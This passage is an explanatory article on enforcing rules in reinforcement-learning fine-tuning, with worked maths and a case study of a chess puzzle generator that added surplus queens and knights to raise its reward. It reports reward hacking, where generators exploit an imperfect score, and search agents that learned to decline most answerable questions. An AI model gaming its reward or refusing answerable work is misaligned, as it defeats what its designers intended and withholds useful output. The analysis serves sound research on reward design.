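# Soft penalties and hard constraints in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

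## How a reward-trained generator works, and where a rule can enter

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a generative model produces complete outputs, a program or a learned judge scores each one, and training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This usually happens after the model has learned to imitate examples. Developers use it on language models, where the score may reflect whether an answer is correct or how much people would like a reply. They also use it on narrower generators, such as the Google DeepMind model that composes chess positions in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025).

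Designers often also want every output to obey a structural rule, such as a length limit on replies or a requirement that a chessboard hold no more pieces than a game starts with. A soft penalty lowers the reward for outputs that break the rule but leaves them possible, while a hard constraint makes them impossible regardless of their reward. The violation rate is the share of generated outputs that break the rule. Understanding why only some methods can bring that rate to zero requires knowing roughly what happens between the first token and the parameter update.

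### Generating an output

The model writes its output as a string of tokens, the units of its vocabulary: words, fragments of words, or the letters and digits that encode a chess position. At each step a neural network reads everything written so far and gives every token $a$ in the vocabulary a score $l_a$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_b e^{l_b}}$$

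The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer string, until it draws a token that marks the end. Seen as a rule for choosing the next token, the model is a policy, written $\pi$. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

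A softmax policy with finite logits gives some probability to every string its vocabulary can spell, including those that break the rule, because an exponential is never zero. Training can shrink that probability a great deal, but it cannot make it exactly zero.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe generation as a sequence of decisions in which every step earns zero reward until the end marker, when the whole score $R(x,y)$ arrives. This is hard to avoid for a chess puzzle, since nobody can judge the solution of a half-written board. It also means that an extra queen near the start of the string brings no penalty until the string is complete.

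### The policy-gradient update

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. There are far too many possible outputs to list, so training estimates the direction of improvement from a sample. The basic formula comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm of 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

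The gradient of the log-probability of $y$ is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of $y$ fastest. The reward determines the size of the step in that direction.

In practice, training first subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage, and its sign determines whether the output becomes more or less likely. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient if $b$ is independent of the output it applies to. Probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own outputs, and multiplying it by a constant still gives an average of zero. A popular baseline is the mean reward of a batch of outputs to the same prompt, which isn't quite independent of each output because it includes that output's own reward. Han and Hu show that this is harmless because, compared with using the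 mean of the *other* outputs, it only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a batch of $G$, and the learning rate absorbs that factor.

For example, suppose a policy outputs a single token, either A, B, C or D, and its only parameters are the four logits. If all the logits equal 1, each token has probability 0.25. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through the same set-up. If the policy produces A, the gradient of A's log-probability with respect to the logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The first entry is one minus the probability of A, and each of the others is minus the probability of the corresponding token.

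Now suppose each token comes up once in a batch of four outputs. A and D get a reward of 1, B and C get 0, and the mean is 0.5. D also breaks a rule, but this does not yet affect its reward.

| Output | Reward | Advantage | Advantage × gradient, for the logits of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | +0.125, −0.375, +0.125, +0.125 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | +0.125, +0.125, −0.375, +0.125 |
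| D | 1 | +0.5 | −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, +0.375 |
| Batch average | 0.5 | 0 | +0.125, −0.125, −0.125, +0.125 |

With a learning rate of 1, the logits become 1.125, 0.875, 0.875 and 1.125. A and D rise from 25% to about 28.1% each, and B and C fall to about 21.9% each, so the rule-breaking output gains as much probability as the good one.

The baseline made no difference in that batch because every token was drawn once. It matters when some tokens are drawn more often than others. Suppose the policy draws A, A, B and C, and each draw earns a reward of 1. Without a baseline, the average update is (+0.25, 0, 0, −0.25), so D becomes less likely only because it wasn't drawn. With the mean reward as the baseline, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change, as it should when all the scores are equal.

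Two things change in a real model. First, an output has many tokens but only one advantage. The output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and *ARCA* (2026) explains that the common methods apply the same advantage to every token. A penalty for one surplus queen therefore pushes down every token on that board, including those that didn't cause the error. It takes many batches, in which those other tokens also appear on good boards, to isolate the token that did.

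The generator also shares parameters between contexts, whereas the toy policy had a separate logit for each choice. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove for one class of softmax policies that lowering an option's probability where it is invalid can also lower it where the option is valid, in situations the policy has not yet visited. Chess notation is prone to this problem because the surplus queen and the first queen use the same letter.

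Current algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, add techniques for stability and efficiency, but their updates are still based on the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability.

### The KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the full objective

Two more terms usually join the reward. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. After a given string $h$ of earlier tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

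$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h)\right]$$

where the average runs over next tokens $a$ drawn from the policy.

The KL penalty is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the policy favours tokens that the reference model rarely writes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. The textbook also explains that the reward is given at the end of the output, while the KL penalty is applied at each token. This timing matters for rules. If the reference model rarely writes a third black knight, the penalty for writing one is applied at the knight itself.

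Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for higher entropy. Designers add it because reward maximisation alone tends to concentrate the policy on a few outputs that happen to score well. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that entropy does not measure whether the likely outputs are correct, so the bonus does not account for quality.

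Put together, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \gamma\, H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights of zero or more that the designer sets. One can compute the last two terms over whole outputs or as averages over tokens, and the choice changes what a given $\beta$ or $\gamma$ amounts to, so coefficients from different papers do not compare directly. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both zero only the expected reward is left. Nothing then ties the policy to the model it started from, which, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, opens the door to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what earlier training had taught.

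The two extra terms overlap. Averaging the two logarithms in the KL formula separately gives $\mathrm{KL} = -H(\pi_\theta) - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;+\; (\beta + \gamma)\, H(\pi_\theta) \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

So a KL penalty includes an entropy bonus. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the penalty to language models, lists this among the penalty's purposes. In the four-token example, where the reference model is uniform, the two are equivalent. The update raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.0078 and lowers the entropy by the same amount, from 1.3863 to 1.3785. They differ when the reference model is not uniform, because the last term then penalizes outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability.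 A plain entropy bonus has no such term and rewards variety among illegal outputs as much as among legal ones, so it can work against a rule.

### Where a rule can act

This objective does not include the rule, and if the reward omits it too, reward hacking may result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the paper's example, three rooms matter equally, but a cleaning robot is rewarded only for the attic, so cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

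Output D, which received a reward of 1 despite breaking the rule, is a small example of this. A designer can intervene at five points as it moves through the pipeline.

1. On the token probabilities. A token mask replaces the logit of a forbidden token with a huge negative number before the softmax, which in effect gives that token probability zero and rescales the rest. Huang and Ontañón mask one of their four options, and each of the other three goes from 0.25 to 0.33. The forbidden option also gets a gradient of zero, so the update leaves its underlying logit alone. With such a mask D never enters the batch.

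2. On the finished output. Under rejection, a checker discards any output that breaks the rule and the generator draws again. If the violation rate is $v$, this takes $1/(1-v)$ draws on average for each accepted output: about 1.4 when 30% of outputs break the rule, but 100 when 99% do. Feng and colleagues do something of the kind in an evolutionary search that they ran alongside their trained model, where the program repeats its random edits to a board until the result is legal.

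3. On its reward. A fixed penalty subtracts a constant, so that a penalty of 2 takes D from 1 to −1. Withheld reward sets it to 0 instead. Either change also moves the batch mean, and with it the advantages of A, B and C, whose own rewards have stayed the same.

4. On its place in the update. Sample removal leaves D out when training computes the gradient, so D is neither rewarded nor punished. This differs from rejection in what a user may see: removal concerns only what the policy learns from, and the finished model can still produce D.

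5. On the penalty weight over time. A fixed penalty requires the designer to guess its size in advance. An adaptive multiplier is a weight that rises while the violation rate is above a target and falls while it is below. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* has a relative of this idea for $\beta$, which can either stay constant or vary during training so as to reach a chosen KL divergence.

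Changing the reward has a drawback that masks and rejection avoid. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, observes that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A penalty for surplus pieces, for example, depends on a program that counts pieces, and any surplus pieces the program misses go unpenalized.

### Two senses of "hard"

The literature uses "hard" for two different properties. One is a sharp threshold in the reward. Feng and colleagues give no positive reward to boards whose entropy falls below a cutoff. They call this a hard threshold and suggest adaptive multipliers as a softer alternative. The threshold affects only the reward, so the generator can still write boards below the cutoff.

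The other property, which a hard constraint requires, is that an output cannot occur at all. A reward filter is hard only in the first sense. It acts on the policy through the gradient, which moves logits by finite amounts, so some probability of a violation always remains. The pressure also fades as violations become rarer, because fewer of them appear in each batch for the update to push down. Feng and colleagues also call their entropy filter a "mask", which is confusing because the word elsewhere means blocking tokens during generation.

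Token masks and rejection are hard in the second sense, but only for the part of the rule that they encode. In Huang and Ontañón's game experiments, the mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so agents could still issue invalid commands by getting the other parameters wrong.

Optimisation theory has its own definitions of hard and soft constraints. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a hard constraint as training only over parameter settings that satisfy the requirement exactly, and a soft one as an extra term in the objective with a weight $\lambda$. Its example scoring function gives 0 to a consistent pair of answers and −1 to an inconsistent one, so exact satisfaction means an average of 0, with no violations. That agrees with the second sense as a goal, though a softmax policy without a mask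 can only approach it. Many constrained problems have a looser requirement, such as a violation rate of at most 5%. A policy can satisfy that bound while one board in twenty has too many pieces, because the constraint applies to the average and not to any particular board. Adaptive multipliers work towards bounds of this kind, so they count as soft penalties even where a paper presents them as constrained optimisation.

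## The chess puzzle generator that exceeded its piece limit

In October 2025, Feng and colleagues reported how often their chess puzzle generator broke a limit on piece counts, with and without a reward change that discouraged violations. They wanted positions with a single best continuation that looks wrong at first glance. Reinforcement learning produced more of these puzzles, but also a growing number of boards with too many queens or knights.

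### The generator and its reward

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 200 million parameters. It was trained only on 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website that automatically extracts puzzles from its users' games. The training data included no composed problems or ordinary text.

Each position is a string of 77 tokens from a vocabulary of 31. Sixty-four of the 77 represent the squares of the board, and the rest record details such as whose turn it is and which castling rights remain. The model places a white queen by writing the letter Q for a square, and the notation allows it to write another Q a few squares later.

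After this supervised stage, the model could write legal positions but rarely good puzzles. In a sample of one million boards, 99.07% were legal, 23.44% had a unique solution and 0.93% were counter-intuitive, but only 0.22% were both unique and counter-intuitive. Feng and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning to raise that last figure. Reinforcement learning could not replace the supervised stage, because a randomly initialised transformer consistently failed to write valid boards and so never produced a puzzle to reward.

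The basic reward for a finished board $s$ is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the solution is unique and counter-intuitive} \\ 0 & \text{if the board is legal but fails either test} \\ -2 & \text{if the board is illegal} \end{cases}$$

Both tests use data from the chess engine Stockfish. The uniqueness test requires the best move's winning chances to exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5. Counter-intuitiveness depends mainly on the critical depth, which is how far ahead Stockfish must search before it first finds the solution. A smaller term penalizes solutions that begin by capturing something valuable, since players look at captures anyway.

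Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, later built a second generator on the same definitions. They put winning chances on a scale from −1 to 1 and write the counter-intuitiveness score as

$$r_{\text{cnt}} = 0.8 \cdot \frac{d}{50} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{v}{9}$$

where $d$ is the critical depth and $v$ is the value of the captured piece, with a queen worth 9. The threshold is 0.1. A solution that captures nothing therefore passes if Stockfish first finds it at depth 7 or later, while one that starts by taking a queen needs depth 13.

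This score is an imperfect proxy for human surprise. Feng and colleagues chose its weights by searching for a combination that ranked 39 good examples above 45 bad ones. On 41 separate test examples, the chosen score reached an average precision of 0.74, where 1 would mean every good example ranked above every bad one. A board could therefore score well because it is hard for the engine, without being interesting to a player.

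The full training objective also had a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and several filters that withheld reward from boards too similar to earlier ones.

### A limit that stands for realism

Feng and colleagues found that the model could easily learn to raise both its reward and its entropy by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. They therefore limited each side to the number of each type of piece it has at the start of a game: one king, one queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns.

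The limit is stricter than the rules of chess. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so a player can legally have a second queen. White can have three knights only if at least one of its eight pawns is gone. Neither side can ever have a ninth pawn or a second king. The limit therefore excludes some impossible boards and many that are legal but unusual. Feng and colleagues accept that boards over the limit may be legal, but object that they look unrealistic, seldom occur in play and appeal less to human players.

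One of the 39 good examples used for the counter-intuitiveness score breaks the piece limit. It has two black queens, three black knights and three white rooks. Black has six pawns left and White has five, so all three extra pieces could have come from promotions. The researchers evidently think a position can break the limit and still be a good puzzle. The limit concerns how natural a board looks, which the puzzle reward does not measure.

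Feng and colleagues enforce the limit by setting the reward of any board that exceeds it to zero. They call this a "piece count penalty", but it withholds the reward the board would otherwise have received, without subtracting anything further.

| Board | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies as a puzzle, within the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Qualifies as a puzzle, over the limit | 1 | 0 |
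| Legal but does not qualify, within the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Legal but does not qualify, over the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Illegal | −2 | −2 |

The rule changes a single row. A failed puzzle with three knights earned nothing before the rule and earns nothing after it.

The last row involves some interpretation because the rule appears in the paper's prose but not in its reward formula. Taken literally, the rule would zero the reward of every board over the limit, raising an illegal board with nine white pawns from −2 to 0, which can't be the intention. Selkee and colleagues check legality first in their version, and the table assumes the same order.

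### The violation rate with and without the rule

Without the rule, the share of boards over the piece limit tended to increase during training and could exceed 30%. The caption to the plots puts it at nearly 35%. Reward and entropy were also high. When Feng and colleagues set the reward for such boards to zero, the share fell to approximately 5%, the only figure they report for training with the rule.

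If the runs were otherwise identical, the only difference was that qualifying puzzles with surplus pieces no longer earned a reward of 1. This change removed most of the violations, which suggests that the reward was causing them. The entropy bonus alone can't have been enough to keep the violation rate above 30%, or the rate would have stayed there.

It is less clear why surplus pieces helped a board to qualify. Feng and colleagues describe a related exploit, in which the model made positions artificially complicated for the engine, for example by letting the defender give meaningless checks. A spare queen would make this easier, since it has 27 possible moves from the centre of an empty board. Extra pieces might therefore increase the depth at which Stockfish finds the solution and so raise the counter-intuitiveness score. They might also have helped boards pass the diversity filters, one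 of which withholds reward when entropy is too low. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either for surplus pieces.

The 5% figure may also be imprecise, because the text does not give the number of random seeds used in the comparison. The fall from over 30% to about 5% is large enough that chance seems unlikely to explain its direction, but another run might well settle at 3% or 8%.

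A more important omission from the text is the reference model's violation rate, which nobody has published. If that model exceeded the limit on 1% of its boards, training with the rule still made violations five times as common. If it did so on 5%, the rule cancelled the whole increase. The lower rate seems more likely, because the training positions came from real games, where a second queen is unusual. But a model that imitates real positions also makes mistakes of its own.

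Violations and reward rose together, which fits the explanation that the model added pieces to increase its reward. The effect of switching the rule on also supports this explanation. A direct test would vary only the weight of the puzzle reward, to see whether a larger reward leads to more violations. Feng and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the diversity filters, but not that weight by itself.

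If the reward curves show the reward used in training, the run with the rule scores lower partly because the rule changes the reward for some boards from 1 to 0. A lower curve wouldn't necessarily mean fewer good puzzles.

The paper gives the 30% as a proportion of "generated puzzles", but it uses "puzzle" both for any board the model writes and for the few that pass the tests. The first sense fits the context better and makes the figure a violation rate over all outputs. Under the second, the figure would cover only a small part of the model's output.

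### Puzzle yield and expert ratings

Reinforcement learning succeeded on its designers' own measure, raising the share of boards that were counter-intuitive and had a unique solution from 0.22% to 2.5%. The best model with supervised training alone reached 0.4%, and the Lichess puzzles scored 2.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from counter-intuitiveness. The share of boards with a unique solution stayed around 20%, even though the reward also required uniqueness.

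The definition of a puzzle used for the 2.5% figure does not include the piece limit, so some of those puzzles may exceed it. If the 5% refers to all generated boards, boards over the limit were about twice as common as successful puzzles. The paper gives no puzzle rate for training without the rule, so it is unclear how many fewer puzzles the model generated because of the rule.

Feng and colleagues also asked eight chess experts, with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, to score puzzles from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). There were ten puzzles from each of four sources, in random order. The reinforcement-learning puzzles were an automatic selection by counter-intuitiveness score. The booklet puzzles were a human selection from the outputs of several generation methods. The average scores were as follows, with standard deviations for realism:

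| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 ± 0.45 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 ± 0.41 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, automatic selection | 2.28 ± 0.38 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet, human selection | 2.59 ± 0.33 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The automatically selected puzzles have the lowest average realism score, 0.25 below the Lichess puzzles, although the paper's text ranks them above Lichess. The gap is smaller than either standard deviation, and with ten puzzles per source it is weak evidence that the trained model's boards look less natural. The same puzzles scored above the Lichess puzzles on creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness, but only the booklet, whose puzzles people picked from the candidates, scored above the books on all three.

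These scores do not show whether the piece limit worked, because none of the four groups came from a model trained without it. The automatic selection also took the highest-scoring boards from a sample of a million, so they are not representative of ordinary output. Sorting by the counter-intuitiveness score would tend to select any boards that exploit weaknesses in that score.

### The same limit in a diffusion model

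Selkee and colleagues reuse the limit in a different kind of generator, a masked diffusion model with 268 million parameters. It starts from a string of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Users can request tactical themes such as a fork or a sacrifice, or fix part of the board and let the model complete it. Xidong Feng and Tom Zahavy co-authored both papers, so the later paper continues the earlier work and is not an independent check on it.

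The reward for their main run is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the board is illegal} \\ 1 + 20\, r_{\text{cnt}}(s) & \text{if it is legal and } F(s) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$F = I_{\text{unique}} \cdot I_{\text{diverse}} \cdot I_{\text{pieces}} \cdot I_{\text{theme}} \cdot I_{\text{move}}$$

Each factor of $F$ is 1 if the board passes a test and 0 if it fails. The tests check that the solution is unique, that the board differs enough from others, that no piece type exceeds its starting count, that the requested themes are present, and that the best move written alongside the board is correct. A single failure makes the product, and therefore the reward, zero. A board with a third knight thus gets the same score as one that lacks a requested fork.

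The reward lost by adding a surplus piece is no longer fixed. A board with a counter-intuitiveness score of 0.1 earns 3 if it passes every test, so it loses three times as much for a surplus piece as it would under the earlier reward. But if the solution captures a queen and Stockfish finds it at depth 1, then $r_{\text{cnt}}$ is −0.084 and the reward is −0.68, even though the board passes every test. Adding a surplus piece would *raise* that reward to 0. Withholding a reward discourages a violation only if the reward would have been positive. Such boards may be too rare to matter, and a second run avoided the problem by replacing $1 + 20\,r_{\text{cnt}}$ with $10\,r_{\text{cnt}}$, with a minimum of zero.

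Selkee and colleagues report no violation rate for the piece limit, and both of their runs include the limit, so there is no run without it for comparison. They do report that illegal boards, which receive −2, fell from about 1.0% to about 0.1% of output in the main run. The difference between that 0.1% and the 5% in the earlier paper doesn't show that negative rewards work better than zero rewards, because the models and the rules are different. The earlier model could also gain reward by adding pieces, whereas an illegal board earns −2 however clever its solution is.

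Training raised the share of boards with a unique solution and the requested themes from 22.37% to 42.32%, but lowered the share that met the earlier definition of a puzzle from 0.41% to 0.23%. In the second run, the share that met that definition rose to 0.85%, but the boards matched the requested themes less well.

### Why about 5% might remain

Some of the first generator's boards may have stayed over the limit because a surplus piece added more reward than the penalty removed. This can happen with a fixed penalty: if a second queen adds 1 to the reward and the penalty is 0.5, the board still gains 0.5. It is harder to see how this would happen when the reward is withheld, because a legal board with a second queen then scores 0. Only illegal boards score lower, at −2. A surplus piece could in principle make one of these legal, for instance by blocking a check that the rules forbid, and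 so raise its reward to 0. But only about 1% of the supervised model's boards were illegal, and few of those would need a surplus piece to become legal.

The learning signal may instead be too weak. A board over the limit earns 0, but so does almost every other board, since only 2.5% qualify as puzzles even after training. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish surplus pieces from ordinary failure, and a policy that rarely succeeds learns little from another zero. The signal also weakens as violations become rarer.

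Alternatively, a term outside the reward may encourage violations. The entropy bonus is the obvious candidate because it applies to every board, including those with zero reward. When Feng and colleagues trained with a large entropy bonus and no piece rule, the model crowded its boards with pieces even though its reward never rose above 0. The KL penalty could also help preserve violations, but only if the reference model already produced them at a similar rate, and its rate is unknown.

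These explanations can all be true at once. Lowering the reward for boards over the limit from 0 to −2 would both increase the penalty and strengthen the signal, so a fall in violations would not show which change caused it. Larger batches would make the signal steadier without changing the penalty. Removing only the entropy bonus would test whether it sustains the violations. Feng and colleagues give no piece-count results for any of these changes.

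## Subtracting a fixed penalty

If the rule carries a fixed penalty of $\lambda$, breaking it still raises the policy's total reward whenever the policy gains more than $\lambda$ on another objective by doing so. Training then makes such violations more common.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

How much more common they become depends on the KL penalty. Take the objective for a single prompt, with no entropy bonus and with the KL divergence computed over whole outputs. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

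$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward and rescales them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the same result in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, although their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here. They point out that a weaker KL penalty turns even small gaps in reward into large gaps in probability.

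Now let the reward be $R(y) = w\,r(y) - \lambda\,c(y)$. Here $r$ is the score on the other objective, such as puzzle quality, $w$ is its weight, and $c$ is 1 if the output breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the algebra short, assume that the score is constant within each class: all compliant outputs have the same $r$, and all violating outputs score higher by $\Delta$. Adding up the probabilities in each class then gives the odds of a violation:

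$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{v_0}{1-v_0}\,\exp\left(\frac{w\Delta-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $v_0$ is the reference model's violation rate and $v$ is the rate at the optimum.

If the penalty cancels the gain, so that $\lambda = w\Delta$, the exponent is zero and the violation rate stays at $v_0$. Such a penalty stops training from adding violations but doesn't remove those the reference model already produced. A larger penalty reduces the rate below $v_0$, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

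### One penalty, four reward weights

Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs break the rule, a violation gains 0.5 on the other objective, the penalty is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Weight $w$ | Weighted gain $w\Delta$ | Exponent | Odds multiplied by | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 90 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7 | 1,097 | 92% |

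The penalty is 0.3 in every row, so a designer who raises $w$ to get better puzzles can end up with a model that breaks the rule most of the time. The turning point is $w = 0.6$, where the gain equals the penalty.

Raising the penalty $\lambda$ in proportion to $w$ isn't enough to keep the violation rate down. Doubling both, from $w=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$ to $w=2$ and $\lambda=0.6$, increases the rate from 6.9% to 36%, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. To bring the rate back to 1%, the penalty must be 0.5 at $w=1$ and 1.0 at $w=2$. Each further tenfold cut in the odds needs an extra $\beta\ln 10$, or about 0.23. The extra penalty is small, but designers rarely know $\Delta$, which they need to calculate the total. This is one reason to adjust $\lambda$ automatically during training.

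Assuming equal scores within each class can also make the predicted violation rate too low. Suppose half of the violating outputs gain 1 and the other half gain nothing. The average gain is still 0.5, but at $w=1$ the optimal violation rate is 85% instead of 6.9%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the higher-scoring half. The penalty therefore has to outweigh the largest gains from violations, not the average gain. A real training run may stop before it finds the violations with the largest gains, so it may not reach the optimum that the formula describes.

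The formula also assumes that the training algorithm keeps rewards on the scale the designer chose, but GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of outputs. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, prove that this division can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. They train search agents, which are language models that look up documents before they answer. When the documents contain the answer, an agent earns 1 for a correct answer backed by evidence, 0 for declining to answer and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer.

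In a group where no answer is correct, the only rewards are 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. The standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean are both proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels out of the advantage. For example, if two of eight outputs decline and six are wrong, declining gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10.

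With a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers, an agent should answer whenever its chance of being right is above $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. But when Yang and colleagues trained agents with advantages divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the agents declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They report that without this division, the penalty changed behaviour in the expected direction. The division would have a similar effect in a group of failed chess puzzles where only some have surplus pieces, because a penalty of 0.01 for surplus pieces would produce the same advantages as a penalty of 10.

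### One extra queen or five

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward whether a board has one surplus queen or five, so after the first surplus queen, additional ones don't increase the penalty. A graded penalty grows with the number of surplus queens, either proportionally or faster.

Suppose each surplus queen adds 0.2 to the weighted puzzle reward. The table shows the net change in reward under three penalties.

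| Surplus queens | Gain before penalty | Flat: 0.3 per board | Linear: 0.3 per queen | Quadratic: 0.1 × queens² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The flat penalty discourages a single surplus queen but leaves five profitable, so it could make violations rarer but much worse. The quadratic penalty prevents large violations but leaves small ones profitable. The linear penalty makes every violation unprofitable here because it subtracts more for each surplus queen than that queen adds to the reward.

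The best choice of penalty depends on what the rule is for. If any violation makes an output useless, as with a file that won't open, the only reason to penalize larger violations more is that a graded penalty gives training a direction to improve in. For example, removing one of five surplus queens from a board raises the reward under a graded penalty, even though the board still breaks the rule. Under the flat penalty, the same change only lowers the reward.

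### When a finite penalty is exact

A penalty is exact if maximising the penalised reward gives the same solution as maximising the original reward subject to the limit. Whether a finite weight can achieve this depends on the penalty's shape near the limit.

Suppose an excess $x$, such as energy use above an allowance, varies continuously and each unit gains $g$. With a linear penalty, the net gain is $(g-\lambda)x$, so the best choice is $x=0$ once $\lambda$ exceeds $g$. With a quadratic penalty, the net gain is $gx-\mu x^2$, which is largest at $x = g/(2\mu)$. This is above zero for every finite $\mu$ because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a small enough excess always gains more than it loses. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states more generally that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to enforce a limit exactly, while some penalties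 with a kink at the limit can do so with a finite weight, under further conditions.

Piece counts are easier because they are whole numbers. The smallest possible excess is 1, and any $\mu$ above $g$ makes it unprofitable, so even a quadratic penalty needs only a finite weight to make every violation a net loss.

Two repairs are common for continuous quantities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) combines a quadratic penalty with a limit stricter than the real one, which leaves a margin for small excesses. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) changes the shape of the penalty near the limit so that a finite penalty factor can bring the policy back within it.

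Most exactness results in reinforcement learning concern an average over outputs. The method in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts

$$\kappa\,\max\{0,\; C(\pi) - d\}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the policy's average cost, such as its violation rate, and $d$ is the permitted level. The paper proves that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is large enough relative to the Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra reward the policy could earn per unit of loosening in the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove a similar theorem for their own training update.

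This differs from charging a fixed amount for each violation. In the worked example with $w=1$, suppose the permitted rate is 5%. The Lagrange multiplier is the gain from a violation minus what the KL penalty charges for one more violation at that rate:

$$w\Delta - \beta\ln\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.01/0.99} = 0.5 - 0.165 = 0.335$$

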